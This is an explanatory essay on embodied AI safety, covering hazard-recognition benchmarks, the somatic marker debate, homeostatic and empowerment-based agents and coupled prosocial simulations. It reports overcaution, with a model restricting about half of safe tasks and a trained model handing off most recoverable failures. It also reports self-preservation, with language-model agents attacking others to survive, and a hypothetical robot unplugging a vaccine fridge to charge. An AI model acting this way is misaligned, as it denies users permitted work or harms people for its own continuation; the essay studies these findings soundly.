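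√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is one-half and the agent does at least 80% as well as the best possible agent, the estimate is within 0.11 of the truth when *n* is 51, and within 0.04 when *n* is 501. An agent that copes with long tasks must therefore have learned how its world works in some detail, however its developers trained it.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a lever releases a ball on some unknown fraction of pulls. An investigator tells the agent to choose one of two goals for the next 100 pulls, either getting at most 30 balls or getting more than 30. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. By raising the cutoff from 30 until the agent switches goals, the investigator learns roughly how often the lever works without looking inside the agent.

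Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the next state, unlike one that plans ahead, needs no model of this kind. Such an agent can choose perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

None of this shows that a system must act to learn. The theorem shows that acting skilfully requires knowledge of the world, but leaves open whether a predictor could gain the same knowledge another way. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles as "essentially world models". In their experiment, set in a random world with 20 states and five actions, the agent learned from records of actions chosen at random. Random actions work like the coin toss in the hospital, so the records contained the information that observation alone would lack.

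The theorem also guarantees less knowledge than it may seem to. An agent might know that pressing a switch lights a lamp and starts a fan, but never learn whether the fan draws its power through the lamp. It can achieve its goals without knowing this until someone removes the lamp. An accurate model of what will happen also doesn't specify what would be bad, so a robot may predict exactly how a glass will shatter and still push it off the table.

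### Recognising a hazard and removing it

Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, compared models' answers about household dangers with their actions in response to them. They added six kinds of hazard to 30 simulated kitchens: appliance misuse, tripping hazards, fire, property damage, spoiled food and dirt. In one scene, a robot has to wash a butter knife when there is a phone in the sink.

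In the question test, a model gets the robot's view of the scene and reports whether anything is dangerous and, if so, what. In the action test, a separate copy of the same model controls the robot and chooses its next step from a list. To pass, it has to take the phone out before continuing with the knife. Its instructions include a worked example of a robot dealing with a different type of hazard. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues always supplied the correct history of earlier steps, so that a model could not fail at the sink because of mistakes it had made earlier.

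They tested eleven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families, first with images alone and then with images and a written description of the visible objects. The table gives the average success rates of the larger models.

| Model | Recognised, images only | Removed, images only | Recognised, with description | Removed, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 33.1% | 92.5% | 60.1% |
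| Gemini 1.5-ER | 41.5% | 20.4% | 77.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 39.5% | 7.3% | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 35.1% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 6.5% | 41.0% | 7.0% |

Cost limited the test of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 100 examples, so its figures are less certain. The gap is wide for all five models and remains when the model has a written description of the scene, so poor visual perception does not explain it. The models were not generally bad at planning either. Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected next step 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard. When there was a hazard, most wrong choices were steps towards finishing the original task.

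Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then had one copy of a model look for hazards and pass its findings to the copy controlling the robot. This raised Qwen 3 VL 32B's success on appliance-misuse hazards from 0.7% to 71.1%, so the controlling copy could clearly carry out the right action once it received a warning. This looks very much like the problem of relevance, in which a system has a fact but does not use it. The second copy did not solve the problem, though, because the model's success with fires fell from 71.2% to 43.7%, and its average over all six hazards rose only to 32.5%.

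Newer models have a similar weakness. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces, factories and public places. A model sees one image, or a sequence of images of a robot at work, and decides whether the robot should go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it can also decide that the robot should try to recover from a failure or call a person. The model must then explain the risk and propose a next step, and its answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

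Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the sixteen models compared, gave completely correct answers to 56.1% of the single images and 61.5% of the sequences. Some errors occurred even when the model had identified the danger. In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right kind of response and identified the risk, compared with 20.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude never approved a harmful request, but it put unnecessary restrictions on about half of the safe tasks shown as single images.

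### Does the gap show that acting teaches safety?

Models that learned mostly from text and pictures can talk about danger and then fail to deal with it. This is consistent with the view of Pezzulo and colleagues but does not establish it, because no model in either study learned anything by acting. Even in the action test, Torres-Fonseca and colleagues showed the models pre-rendered scenes, and each model replied in words. Their study compares two ways of questioning the same system, so we cannot tell from it whether a system with experience of real kitchens would have done better.

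Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. A model passed the question test if it said there was a hazard and described it roughly correctly, but to pass the action test it had to name the one required action and label its purpose as removing a hazard. A "yes" was also weak evidence that a model had recognized a hazard, since nearly all the models reported dangers in more than half of the scenes to which the researchers had added none.

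For spoiled food, the gap was reversed. With images alone, Gemini 1.5-ER recognised the hazard 5.6% of the time but took the correct action 93.5% of the time. A failure to act on recognised hazards would not produce that result. The action test included a worked example and the question test did not, which may have contributed to the difference.

Changing a model's training would give better evidence on the value of acting, and Cui and colleagues did this by training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 written examples of good decisions. The share of its answers that were completely correct rose from 37.3% to 52.2% on single images and from 13.1% to 27.4% on sequences, without any practice in a real or simulated world. It also became too cautious, handing 55.6% of recoverable failures to a person, up from 7.1%. Because *EmbodiSafety* tests answers rather than actions, nobody knows how much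 of the improvement would carry over to a real kitchen.

Models specialised for robots had mixed results. On the sequences, MiMo-Embodied-7B scored 7.8% and RoboBrain2.0-7B 9.6%, both below the smaller, general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B before its extra training. Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 and HomeGuard-8B scored above Qwen3.5-4B, at 16.9% and 20.4%. These scores are weak evidence for or against learning by action, because developers can also use recorded examples to specialise a model for robots.

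A fair experiment would train two copies of one model on the same experience. The first would choose its own actions in a kitchen and see the results, while the second would learn from recordings of everything the first did. If the first copy handled new hazards better, the difference would have to come from choosing the actions. Until someone runs this experiment, the kitchen tests support only the conclusion that question-answering tests overstate how safely a robot will behave.

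An oracle that only checks other systems' plans is different, because its only purpose is to recognise hazards, and for it the false alarms are the more serious finding. If a guardrail wrongly flagged half of an agent's 10,000 daily actions, people would need more than 400 hours a day to review the flagged actions, and few companies would keep the guardrail switched on.

### The price of learning by doing

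A vision model that mistakes bleach for water produces a wrong caption, but if the same model controls a robot in a care home, someone may drink the bleach. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, describes how one misread object can lead to faulty reasoning, then an unsafe plan and finally a dangerous movement. It also reports that each ability a designer adds, from seeing to planning to handling objects, brings new ways to fail. A person who reads an oracle's answer has a chance to catch the mistake before anyone acts on it.

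Learning by acting means making some of these mistakes on purpose. Even when a coin toss decides who gets the drug in the hospital, of every 100 patients who go without it, seven or eight die who would have lived with it. Doctors accept this in a real trial because they don't yet know whether the drug works. It would be much harder to justify letting a robot discover by experiment which objects catch fire near a stove, because any fire brigade could tell it.

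Cui and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they built their tests. Dangerous events are rare in recordings of robots and unsafe to stage, so the team used an AI model to generate videos of them. A simulated kitchen similarly lets a robot start as many fires as it needs to. But a simulator contains only the dangers its programmers thought of, so a robot can learn there that phones shouldn't get wet only if someone already knew this and wrote it into the program.

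## Does having needs or feelings improve an agent's decisions?

In the kitchen tests, AI models often recognised a danger and then carried on with their task. Neurologists have described people who do something similar. One patient, known as E.V.R., had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. He did very well on laboratory tests of reasoning and memory, and could solve ethical dilemmas on paper as well as healthy people. But in his own life he often made choices that harmed him, and he didn't learn from them.

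The neurologist Antonio Damasio developed the *somatic marker hypothesis* to explain such patients. A somatic marker is a bodily reaction, or the brain's representation of one, that a person has learned to associate with a possible choice. For example, a woman's stomach might tighten at the thought of lending money to an unreliable cousin, before she has listed any reasons to refuse. On this theory, E.V.R. could still list reasons for or against a choice but no longer had such reactions to it. Damasio later applied the idea to machines.

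### The Iowa Gambling Task

In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised a card game to measure the problem. Each player gets $2,000 in play money and draws cards from four decks. Every card wins the player money, but some also carry a loss.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
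|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Players don't know these figures, or that the game ends after 100 cards. The 44 healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. E.V.R. and six similar patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played like the healthy group, so brain damage in general was not the cause. Healthy players improved when they played again, but E.V.R. did no better six months later.

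In a version of the task with immediate losses and delayed rewards, the immediate losses influenced the patients more, so greed alone does not explain their choices. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future. They suggested that the patients might be unable to keep future outcomes in mind for long enough, or that the outcomes might come to mind without being marked as good or bad.

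In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) looked for such marks by measuring how much players' skin sweated before each card. They also stopped the game at intervals to ask what players knew. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to draw from them, before they could say what was wrong with those decks. According to The Seattle Times' *Study* (1997), all of them had a hunch by about card 50, and seven out of ten had worked out the strategy by card 80. The other three never did, but still chose well.

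The patients did not sweat before choosing from the bad decks. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) stressed in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that several patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose them. If they chose badly because they lacked this bodily signal, then knowledge alone is not enough for good decisions, and a machine might need some equivalent.

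### Did the body know first?

In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The original experimenters had asked only what players knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland put those questions to 20 students and had another 20 complete a detailed questionnaire, in which they rated each deck, estimated its average result and named the one deck they would keep.

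The original questions produced much the same results as before. With the detailed questions, most players could identify a good choice after 20 cards, and nearly everyone who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it fitted the cards the player had seen so far, because the $100 decks look better at first. They also pointed out that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before having any hunch was not statistically significant.

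If players know which decks are bad, that knowledge may cause the sweating. Sweating also may not indicate a bad choice. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks had more variable payoffs, and players sweated more before choosing from the good decks.

The order of the cards may explain the results of patients with ventromedial damage. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives a payoff table in which the first eight cards of deck B win $800 without a loss, and the ninth costs $1,250. To play well, people have to give up a choice that has been paying off. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, the patients played about as well as healthy people. Maia and McClelland (2005) took this as evidence that the patients' main difficulty was changing a learned response.

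Bechara and colleagues replied that abandoning a deck requires a "stop" signal, which is emotional. They added that somatic markers may be conscious or unconscious, so the hypothesis does not depend on when players become aware of the strategy. This protects the hypothesis but makes it harder to test. Maia and McClelland answered that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a part of the brain that helps select actions, so a stop signal need not pass through the body. They claimed only that the results could be explained without the hypothesis, not that they had disproved it.

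Later experiments have mostly supported the critics. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, found that players improved after they gained knowledge of the decks, and that they did not sweat differently for good and bad decks. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used payoffs that changed over time, and several tests of skin responses again failed to support the hypothesis.

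There is much stronger evidence that the patients struggle with real decisions than that they lack a bodily signal. Even Bechara and colleagues accept that emotion can make decisions worse, and note that patients without normal emotional reactions do better than healthy people on some tasks. The human evidence therefore only weakly supports the idea that a machine would make better decisions if it had feelings.

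### A robot that can be hurt

In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, fragile materials. Engineers usually protect a robot with a harder shell or give it more computing power, but Man and Damasio wanted to start by making it vulnerable, as Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte (2022) explain in *Mind the matter*. The robot would have to keep its body within a narrow range of conditions to go on working. If it gripped a broken bottle, for instance, its soft hand would tear and it would then be worse at gripping things, while a steel hand would be mostly unharmed.

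The robot would also register these changes as good or bad. According to Chella's summary in *Artificial consciousness* (2023), a change that moves the robot away from its stable state would correspond to a negative feeling, and a change that brings it back would correspond to a positive one. Man and Damasio hoped that these signals would motivate the robot and help it adapt to a changing world.

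Some robots already have simple versions of needs. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) describes physical robots that earn rewards for keeping an internal state near its best level. But a designer can often add a "hunger" number to a robot that works just as well whether the number is high or low. Man and Damasio wanted a robot with real bodily stakes, and a number in a program provides those only if the program gets worse at something when the number is far from its best level.

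### How a need becomes a reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how an agent could learn from its needs. Let *x₁*, *x₂* and so on be the levels of its internal variables, such as energy and water, and let *g₁*, *g₂* and so on be their *set points*, the levels the agent should maintain. The *drive* combines the distances from all the set points into one number:

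*D* = ( |*g₁* − *x₁*|ⁿ + |*g₂* − *x₂*|ⁿ + … )^(1/*m*)

The constants *n* and *m* determine how sharply the drive rises with distance. The agent's reward is the amount by which its drive falls in one step. In the version that Yoshida and Man (2025) use in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, this is

*r* = β(*Dₜ* − *Dₜ₊₁*)

where β is a positive constant that sets the scale of the rewards.

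Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 2. If energy is the only need, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the squared distance between the energy level and 10. The table shows what the same meal is worth at different levels of hunger, with β = 1.

| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
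| 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The hungriest agent gets five times as much reward from the meal as one that is only a little hungry, and an agent that is already full gets a negative reward from eating. The hungriest agent gains more because the drive rises faster the further energy is from the set point. If the drive were simply the distance from the set point, each of the first three meals would give a reward of 2.

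One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If the agent with 4 units of energy is equally short of water, the meal reduces its drive from about 50.9 to 39.4, so the reward is 11.5 instead of 20. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why animals with one urgent need lose interest in things that satisfy other needs.

They also proved that an agent that maximises its total reward keeps its internal state as close to the set points as it can over time, provided that later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent with 4 units of energy can reach its set point of 10 in two steps. It can eat steadily, going from 4 to 6 to 10, or let its energy drop to 1 before it eats. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, both routes earn 36, because the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends. If a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, the steady route earns 34.4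 and the risky one 27.9.

An agent can learn to avoid extreme states without reaching them. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent that knew nothing about its needs started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time. Over a million steps it never got more than 40 units away, because it learned to turn back after small moves in the wrong direction. Such learning would help less where a single step can be fatal, as on the edge of a roof.

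The same theory explains some poor decisions. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food by its taste before they digest it, which would explain why they seek out saccharin even though it contains no energy. A robot that judged a charger by its appearance could make a similar mistake. Still, the theory explains a lot of animal behaviour, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to the appetite for salt. The theory does not show that an agent with needs makes better decisions about anything else. To test that, researchers would have to give the same task to agents with and without needs.

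### A network that fed on digits

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, made such a comparison with a small neural network that identified handwritten digits. They made the digits affect the network's *learning rate*, which controls how much it adjusts itself after each picture. The digits 0 to 4 lowered the rate and 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, for example once every 100 pictures, the network could accept or refuse a digit's effect:

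1. It identified the digit, say as a 7, which would raise its learning rate by a fixed amount.
2. It tested two simulated versions of itself on the most recent pictures and their labels, one at the current rate and one at the higher rate.
3. If the version with the higher rate was more accurate, the network accepted the digit and changed its rate. Otherwise it kept the old one.

While the network was learning, the experimenters kept swapping the labels of two digits chosen at random. After one swap, every picture of a 0 counted as a nine and every picture of a 9 as a zero. This is *concept shift*, in which the right answer for the same input changes over time. The swap also reversed the effects of those pictures on the learning rate.

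Man and colleagues compared this network with one that had a constant learning rate and one whose rate drifted at random, running each 20 times. With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate. With up to about ten swaps per pass through the data, the network with needs was only slightly worse. With 500 swaps, or one every 100 pictures, the constant-rate network did little better than guessing, while the network with needs kept improving. The results were similar for pictures of clothing.

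When calm and turbulent periods alternated, the network with needs had the best average accuracy. It raised its rate quickly when the swaps became frequent, but did not lower it much afterwards, so it could do relatively badly in later calm periods.

The experiment shows that a network that adjusts its learning rate can cope with constant change much better than one that doesn't. It is less clear whether need contributed to this result. The network tested each new rate on recent labelled pictures before adopting it, and an ordinary program could do the same without treating the digits as food. Man and colleagues did not test such a program as a control. They also did not compare their method with Adam, a standard way of adjusting the size of learning steps, although they argue that such methods are poorly suited to changing tasks.

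The published pseudocode also casts doubt on Man and colleagues' argument that the network is vulnerable because it may misidentify a digit and so misjudge the digit's effect. In the pseudocode, the rate changes according to the network's guess, whether or not the guess is right. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7 and accepts it, its rate goes up as predicted. The network can still choose a bad rate, but a wrong guess does not have unexpected effects like those of drinking bleach by mistake.

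Researchers still cite the experiment, for instance in *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026), but these citations don't show that anyone has replicated it. Man later moved from digits to simulated agents that need food, working with Yoshida to study when such agents help each other. The 2022 results come from two collections of small, simple pictures, so they provide little evidence of how a robot would cope in a house.

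### Do any of these results need conscious feeling?

An internal signal can guide behaviour as a feeling does without being consciously felt. *Functional affect* is an internal signal that marks states as good or bad for a system and changes what the system does. Conscious feeling is an experience, such as feeling hungry. Researchers can test for functional affect by removing the signal and checking whether behaviour changes, but they have no agreed test for conscious feeling in a machine.

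The agents in Keramati and Gutkin's simulations need only functional affect, because their drive is a number that a program calculates and subtracts. The same is true of the digit network, which compares two accuracy scores. Neither result is a reason to think the program felt hungry or anxious.

The people who played the card game presumably had feelings, but the experiment does not show that the conscious part of a feeling improved their choices. Bechara and colleagues say that a somatic marker can work without reaching consciousness. If they are right, a machine could have the useful part of the mechanism without feeling anything. Their critics' view implies that good play doesn't depend on a bodily signal at all.

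The distinction between functional affect and conscious feeling also matters for the machine's own sake. Chella describes a proposal to halt research on artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer. If functional affect is enough for better decisions, engineers have no practical reason to make a machine conscious. They might still do so by accident, since nobody knows whether a sufficiently complex version of functional affect would come with experience.

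### Does an agent that adapts better behave better?

If needs do help an agent adapt, the agent would be better at meeting them, but not necessarily safer for the people around it. Every term in the drive formula describes the agent's own body, so other people affect the reward only if they make it easier or harder for the agent to meet its needs.

Suppose a clinic robot has the energy levels in the table above, and to use the only free charger it must unplug a fridge full of vaccines. The designers set a penalty of 10 for unplugging the fridge, and the robot considers only its next step. At an energy level of 8, charging is worth 4, so the robot leaves the fridge plugged in. At a level of 4, charging is worth 20, so it unplugs the fridge. The feature that makes food more valuable to a hungry agent also makes a fixed penalty less effective as the agent gets hungrier.

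If the staff moved the fridge every week, a robot that adapted well would find the new socket sooner, but it would be no more careful with the vaccines. A larger penalty would protect the vaccines, but that protection would come from the designers' rule rather than from the robot's needs.

Man and colleagues say their method could improve recommendation systems, which must keep up with people's changing tastes. But a system that adapts well does not necessarily serve the user's interests. They warn that a person who tries to escape an algorithm's suggestions by choosing something different might find that it soon adapts to the new choices.

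Some human evidence connects bodily signals with conduct. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues studied two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities but severely impaired social behaviour, and their bodies reacted abnormally to punishment. The study cannot show that the abnormal reactions caused the impaired behaviour, because it had only two patients and their brain damage may have affected several abilities at once.

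Human emotions also respond to more than a person's own energy or temperature. Bechara and colleagues report that patients with impaired emotions failed to react to the meaning of social scenes, which suggests that healthy people do react to what happens to others. A robot that monitors only its battery has no comparable response. To address this, Man and Damasio proposed giving machines further feelings so that they could empathise. Yoshida and Man later found that simulated agents that regulated only their own energy did not learn to help a hungry partner.

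## Do agents that can be harmed take better care of others?

Christov-Moore and colleagues base their case for embodied AI on long-term planning. They argue that an agent with a fragile body will find reasons to look after others if it plans far enough ahead, and may come to treat them as part of itself. The clinic robot that unplugs the vaccine fridge considers only its next step. If it planned years ahead, it might consider that an outbreak would leave the staff too busy to repair it.

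### From self-maintenance to care

The argument has five steps:

1. A body wears out. Unless an embodied agent works against this, it drifts towards a state from which it cannot recover, so it must maintain itself.
2. An agent cannot foresee every danger. Over a long life, its best protection is to keep many options open and to control which of them comes about.
3. Other agents can widen those options, for instance by sharing information, or narrow them by getting in the way.
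4. An agent that depends on others therefore gains by keeping them able to act.
5. The line between an agent and its surroundings is not fixed, because an agent controls even its own body imperfectly. Others who work with it reliably may come to count as part of the self it is trying to preserve.

Christov-Moore and colleagues measure options by *empowerment*, which is how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. In symbols,

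*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

where *A* is a sequence of actions, *S*′ is the state of the world afterwards, and *I* is the number of bits of information that the actions give about the result. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. In a world without chance, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment. A robot locked in one room has none, and neither does a broken one. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid its own destruction without a separate rule telling it to.

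A body's need for maintenance does not imply that the agent will try to maintain it, so the argument's first step does not follow. A car needs maintenance too, but it does not try to maintain itself. Evolution eliminated organisms that did not try to stay alive, but a factory can keep producing robots that do not try to prevent their own wear. An engineered agent will try to preserve its body only if its training or its designers give it a reason to. Christov-Moore and colleagues want others to matter to the machine "not as an externally imposed value", but they derive this care from a drive that would itself come from the machine's training or designers.

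It makes sense for an agent that faces unknown dangers to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that how it does this depends on how far ahead it plans. The hardest claim to defend is that other people are among the options worth keeping.

### Who is worth preserving?

Suppose a robot in a care home can reach eight rooms by itself. Eight more are in a locked wing, which a technician opens whenever the robot needs to go in.

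| Situation | Rooms the robot can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The technician is there | 16 | 4 bits |
| She is gone, and nobody else has a key | 8 | 3 bits |
| She is gone, but a colleague has a key | 16 | 4 bits |
| She is there, but a resident needs one room kept quiet | 15 | 3.91 bits |

The robot has a good reason to keep the technician healthy as long as she has the only key. Once a colleague has a copy, losing the technician does the robot no harm. The resident opens no doors, and her need for quiet lowers the robot's score by 0.09 bits, so by this measure the robot would be better off without her. The resident would count for more if the measure included everything the robot could do to her, but then the robot would gain from controlling her whether or not she benefited.

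Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that nobody knows who will be useful later, and that death is irreversible. They expect an agent that has learned about irreversible harm to be cautious about drastic actions in general. This gives the robot some reason to keep the resident alive, but perhaps not much. A 1% chance that she will one day be the only person who can open the locked wing would be worth 0.01 bits, about a ninth of what the robot loses because of her quiet room. Eldercare is the first use they mention for such robots, and many people in eldercare can do little for a robot.

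They also accept that one agent's gain can be another's loss, but argue that treating others as rivals is often a mistake, because agents that pool their resources and information can reach more futures together than they could alone. That may well be true on average, but a safety argument also has to cover the exceptions.

Daniel Polani, one of Christov-Moore's co-authors, also co-wrote *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure. When several agents each maximise their own empowerment, the 2013 text explains, they sometimes all end up with a lot of it, but in other situations one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it.

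In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to maximise one user's empowerment in a five-by-five grid, where a bystander was also trying to reach places. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained one reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on its abilities. In one layout, boxes trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left them there because moving them did nothing for the user. The user did not depend on the bystander, so the experiment does not count against the claim that agents preserve those they need, but it does show that an assistant can disempower people its user does not need.

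In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models control simulated agents that died when their energy ran out. In one test, two agents were side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models did so in half, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3%. All the models faced the same danger, so the difference must come from the models themselves. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

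### Can other people become part of the self?

The idea that the self can expand is meant to explain care for others that doesn't depend on their usefulness. People seem to identify quickly with those who imitate them or move in time with them. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent learns a model of what it can predict and rely on, and whatever coordinates well with its own future states may enter that model as part of itself.

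However, if an agent counts things as part of itself based on their reliability, a charging station would qualify more easily than a confused patient who refuses her medicine one day and takes it the next. An agent also may not protect everything it counts as part of itself. A lizard sheds its tail to escape a predator, and a robot might reasonably discard a worn-out arm. An agent that regarded a colleague as part of itself could still treat her as expendable.

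### Three worlds with food to share

Yoshida and Man tested whether agents with needs learn to help each other. They took the idea for their first simulated world from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each is either fed or hungry, and a fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step. The Possessor can eat, which leaves it fed, or pass the food, which leaves the Partner fed. If either is hungry for ten steps in a row, the simulation restarts.

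The Possessor earns a reward when its drive falls, as in the homeostatic learning described earlier. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of it. "Cognitive empathy" lets the Possessor see how hungry the Partner is. "Affective empathy" is affective coupling, which adds part of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

*D* = *D*(Possessor) + *w* · *D*(Partner), with *w* = 0.5

| Version | Can it see the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's drive count? | Did it learn to help? |
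|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | No |
| Affective | No | Yes | Yes, often when the Partner was not hungry |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes, more selectively |

They trained each version 20 times. Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food to its Partner, and the pair did not survive long. With coupling, the pair survived much longer because the Possessor fed them both. The affective version could not tell when its Partner was hungry, so it passed more food than necessary.

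In the second world, the Partner sits at one end of a row of five positions and the food is at the other, so the Possessor has to carry the food to the Partner. Energy now falls gradually, by 0.003 per step, and a portion of food restores 0.1. Again, only the coupled versions learned to help.

In the third world, both agents move freely over a two-dimensional field and either can feed the other. An agent with very low energy cannot move. At each step, each agent also has a 0.05% chance of an accident that immobilises it until its partner brings food. Uncoupled agents did not learn to rescue each other, even though either might need rescuing. In one recorded example, a coupled agent collected a piece of food, returned to its stranded partner and fed it enough to get it moving.

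### Why the fed agent shares

The result in the first world follows from a short calculation. Yoshida and Man set the drive at −ln *P**, where *P** expresses how desirable a state is. Being fed has a *P** of 0.95 and being hungry 0.05, so the drive is 0.051 when an agent is fed and 2.996 when it is hungry, a difference of about 2.944.

Suppose the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor passes the food, it has a 10% chance of becoming hungry itself, which raises its expected drive by 0.1 × 2.944 = 0.294. Feeding the Partner lowers the Partner's drive by 2.944, and half of that, 1.472, counts as a benefit to the Possessor. The Possessor passes the food because 1.472 is greater than 0.294. The same calculation covers the other cases.

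| Possessor | Partner | Benefit of eating | Benefit of passing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Hungry | 0.294 | 1.472 | Pass |
| Hungry | Hungry | 2.944 | 1.472 | Eat |
| Fed | Fed | 0.294 | 0.147 | Eat |
| Hungry | Fed | 2.944 | 0.147 | Eat |

When both are hungry, the Possessor feeds itself first and can feed the Partner at the next step. A fed Possessor breaks even on sharing with a hungry Partner when *w* × 2.944 = 0.294, which gives a weight of 0.1, and it shares at any larger weight. The table covers only one step ahead, whereas the trained agents also took later rewards into account.

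If *w* is zero, passing has no benefit in any row. Seeing the Partner's hunger cannot change that, because the Possessor's drive does not depend on it. Yoshida and Man worked out before running the simulation that an uncoupled Possessor should always eat, so the failure of cognitive empathy in this world followed from the design.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern in a smaller program that plans ahead but does not learn. Helping stopped when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it a false reading of the partner's energy. The agent needed a weight of about 0.91 to share one piece of food, roughly nine times the break-even weight above, so a weight that produces care in one world may be too low in another. When Sanyal raised the energy costs in a longer task, no weight up to 1 led to a rescue in the time available. In this program,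 the partner's state could affect the agent's choice only through the coupling, and Sanyal warns that richer systems might learn to help by observation alone.

### Do these experiments support the longer argument?

In Yoshida and Man's worlds, agents with only their own needs did not help anyone. This does not fit the argument of Christov-Moore and colleagues, who cite the work as the most directly relevant evidence for their account of care. They argued that agents with needs would come to value others for the sake of their own future.

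That failure does not refute the argument either, because the agents discounted future rewards too heavily for the experiment to test it. Yoshida and Man made each reward count for 99% as much as one received a step earlier. On the open field, an agent's own next accident is on average 2,000 steps away, and at that distance a reward counts for about two billionths of an immediate one, so the agent has almost nothing to gain from keeping a future rescuer alive. The experimenters also restarted the simulation after a death, so the agents were not mortal in the sense that Christov-Moore and colleagues require. None of these studies tested whether uncoupled agents would start to rescue each other if they discounted future rewards much less.

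The other simulation that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite, from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), involves an agent that can press a lever to open a fence confining its pet. The agent's objective rewards variety in its own actions and in the state of the world, which the designers defined to include the pet's position. When both kinds of variety had equal weight, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time. When only variety in its actions counted, the pet stayed confined most of the time. As Christov-Moore and colleagues say, the agent helped without any explicit objective concerning others, but because the designers counted the pet's position, the objective indirectly rewarded the pet's freedom.

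### Does the coupling need a body?

In both simulations, the care came from a term that people had added. Yoshida and Man (2024) drew much the same conclusion in an earlier version of their study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

An agent with no needs could also have the term for the Partner's drive. Removing *D*(Possessor) from the formula leaves only that term. The Possessor then has no reason to eat, so it passes the food whenever the Partner is hungry. In this world, a Possessor with needs is less helpful because it sometimes feeds itself first.

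Designers have already tried versions of this that don't rely on a vulnerable body. Yang and colleagues retrained their assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the retrained one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

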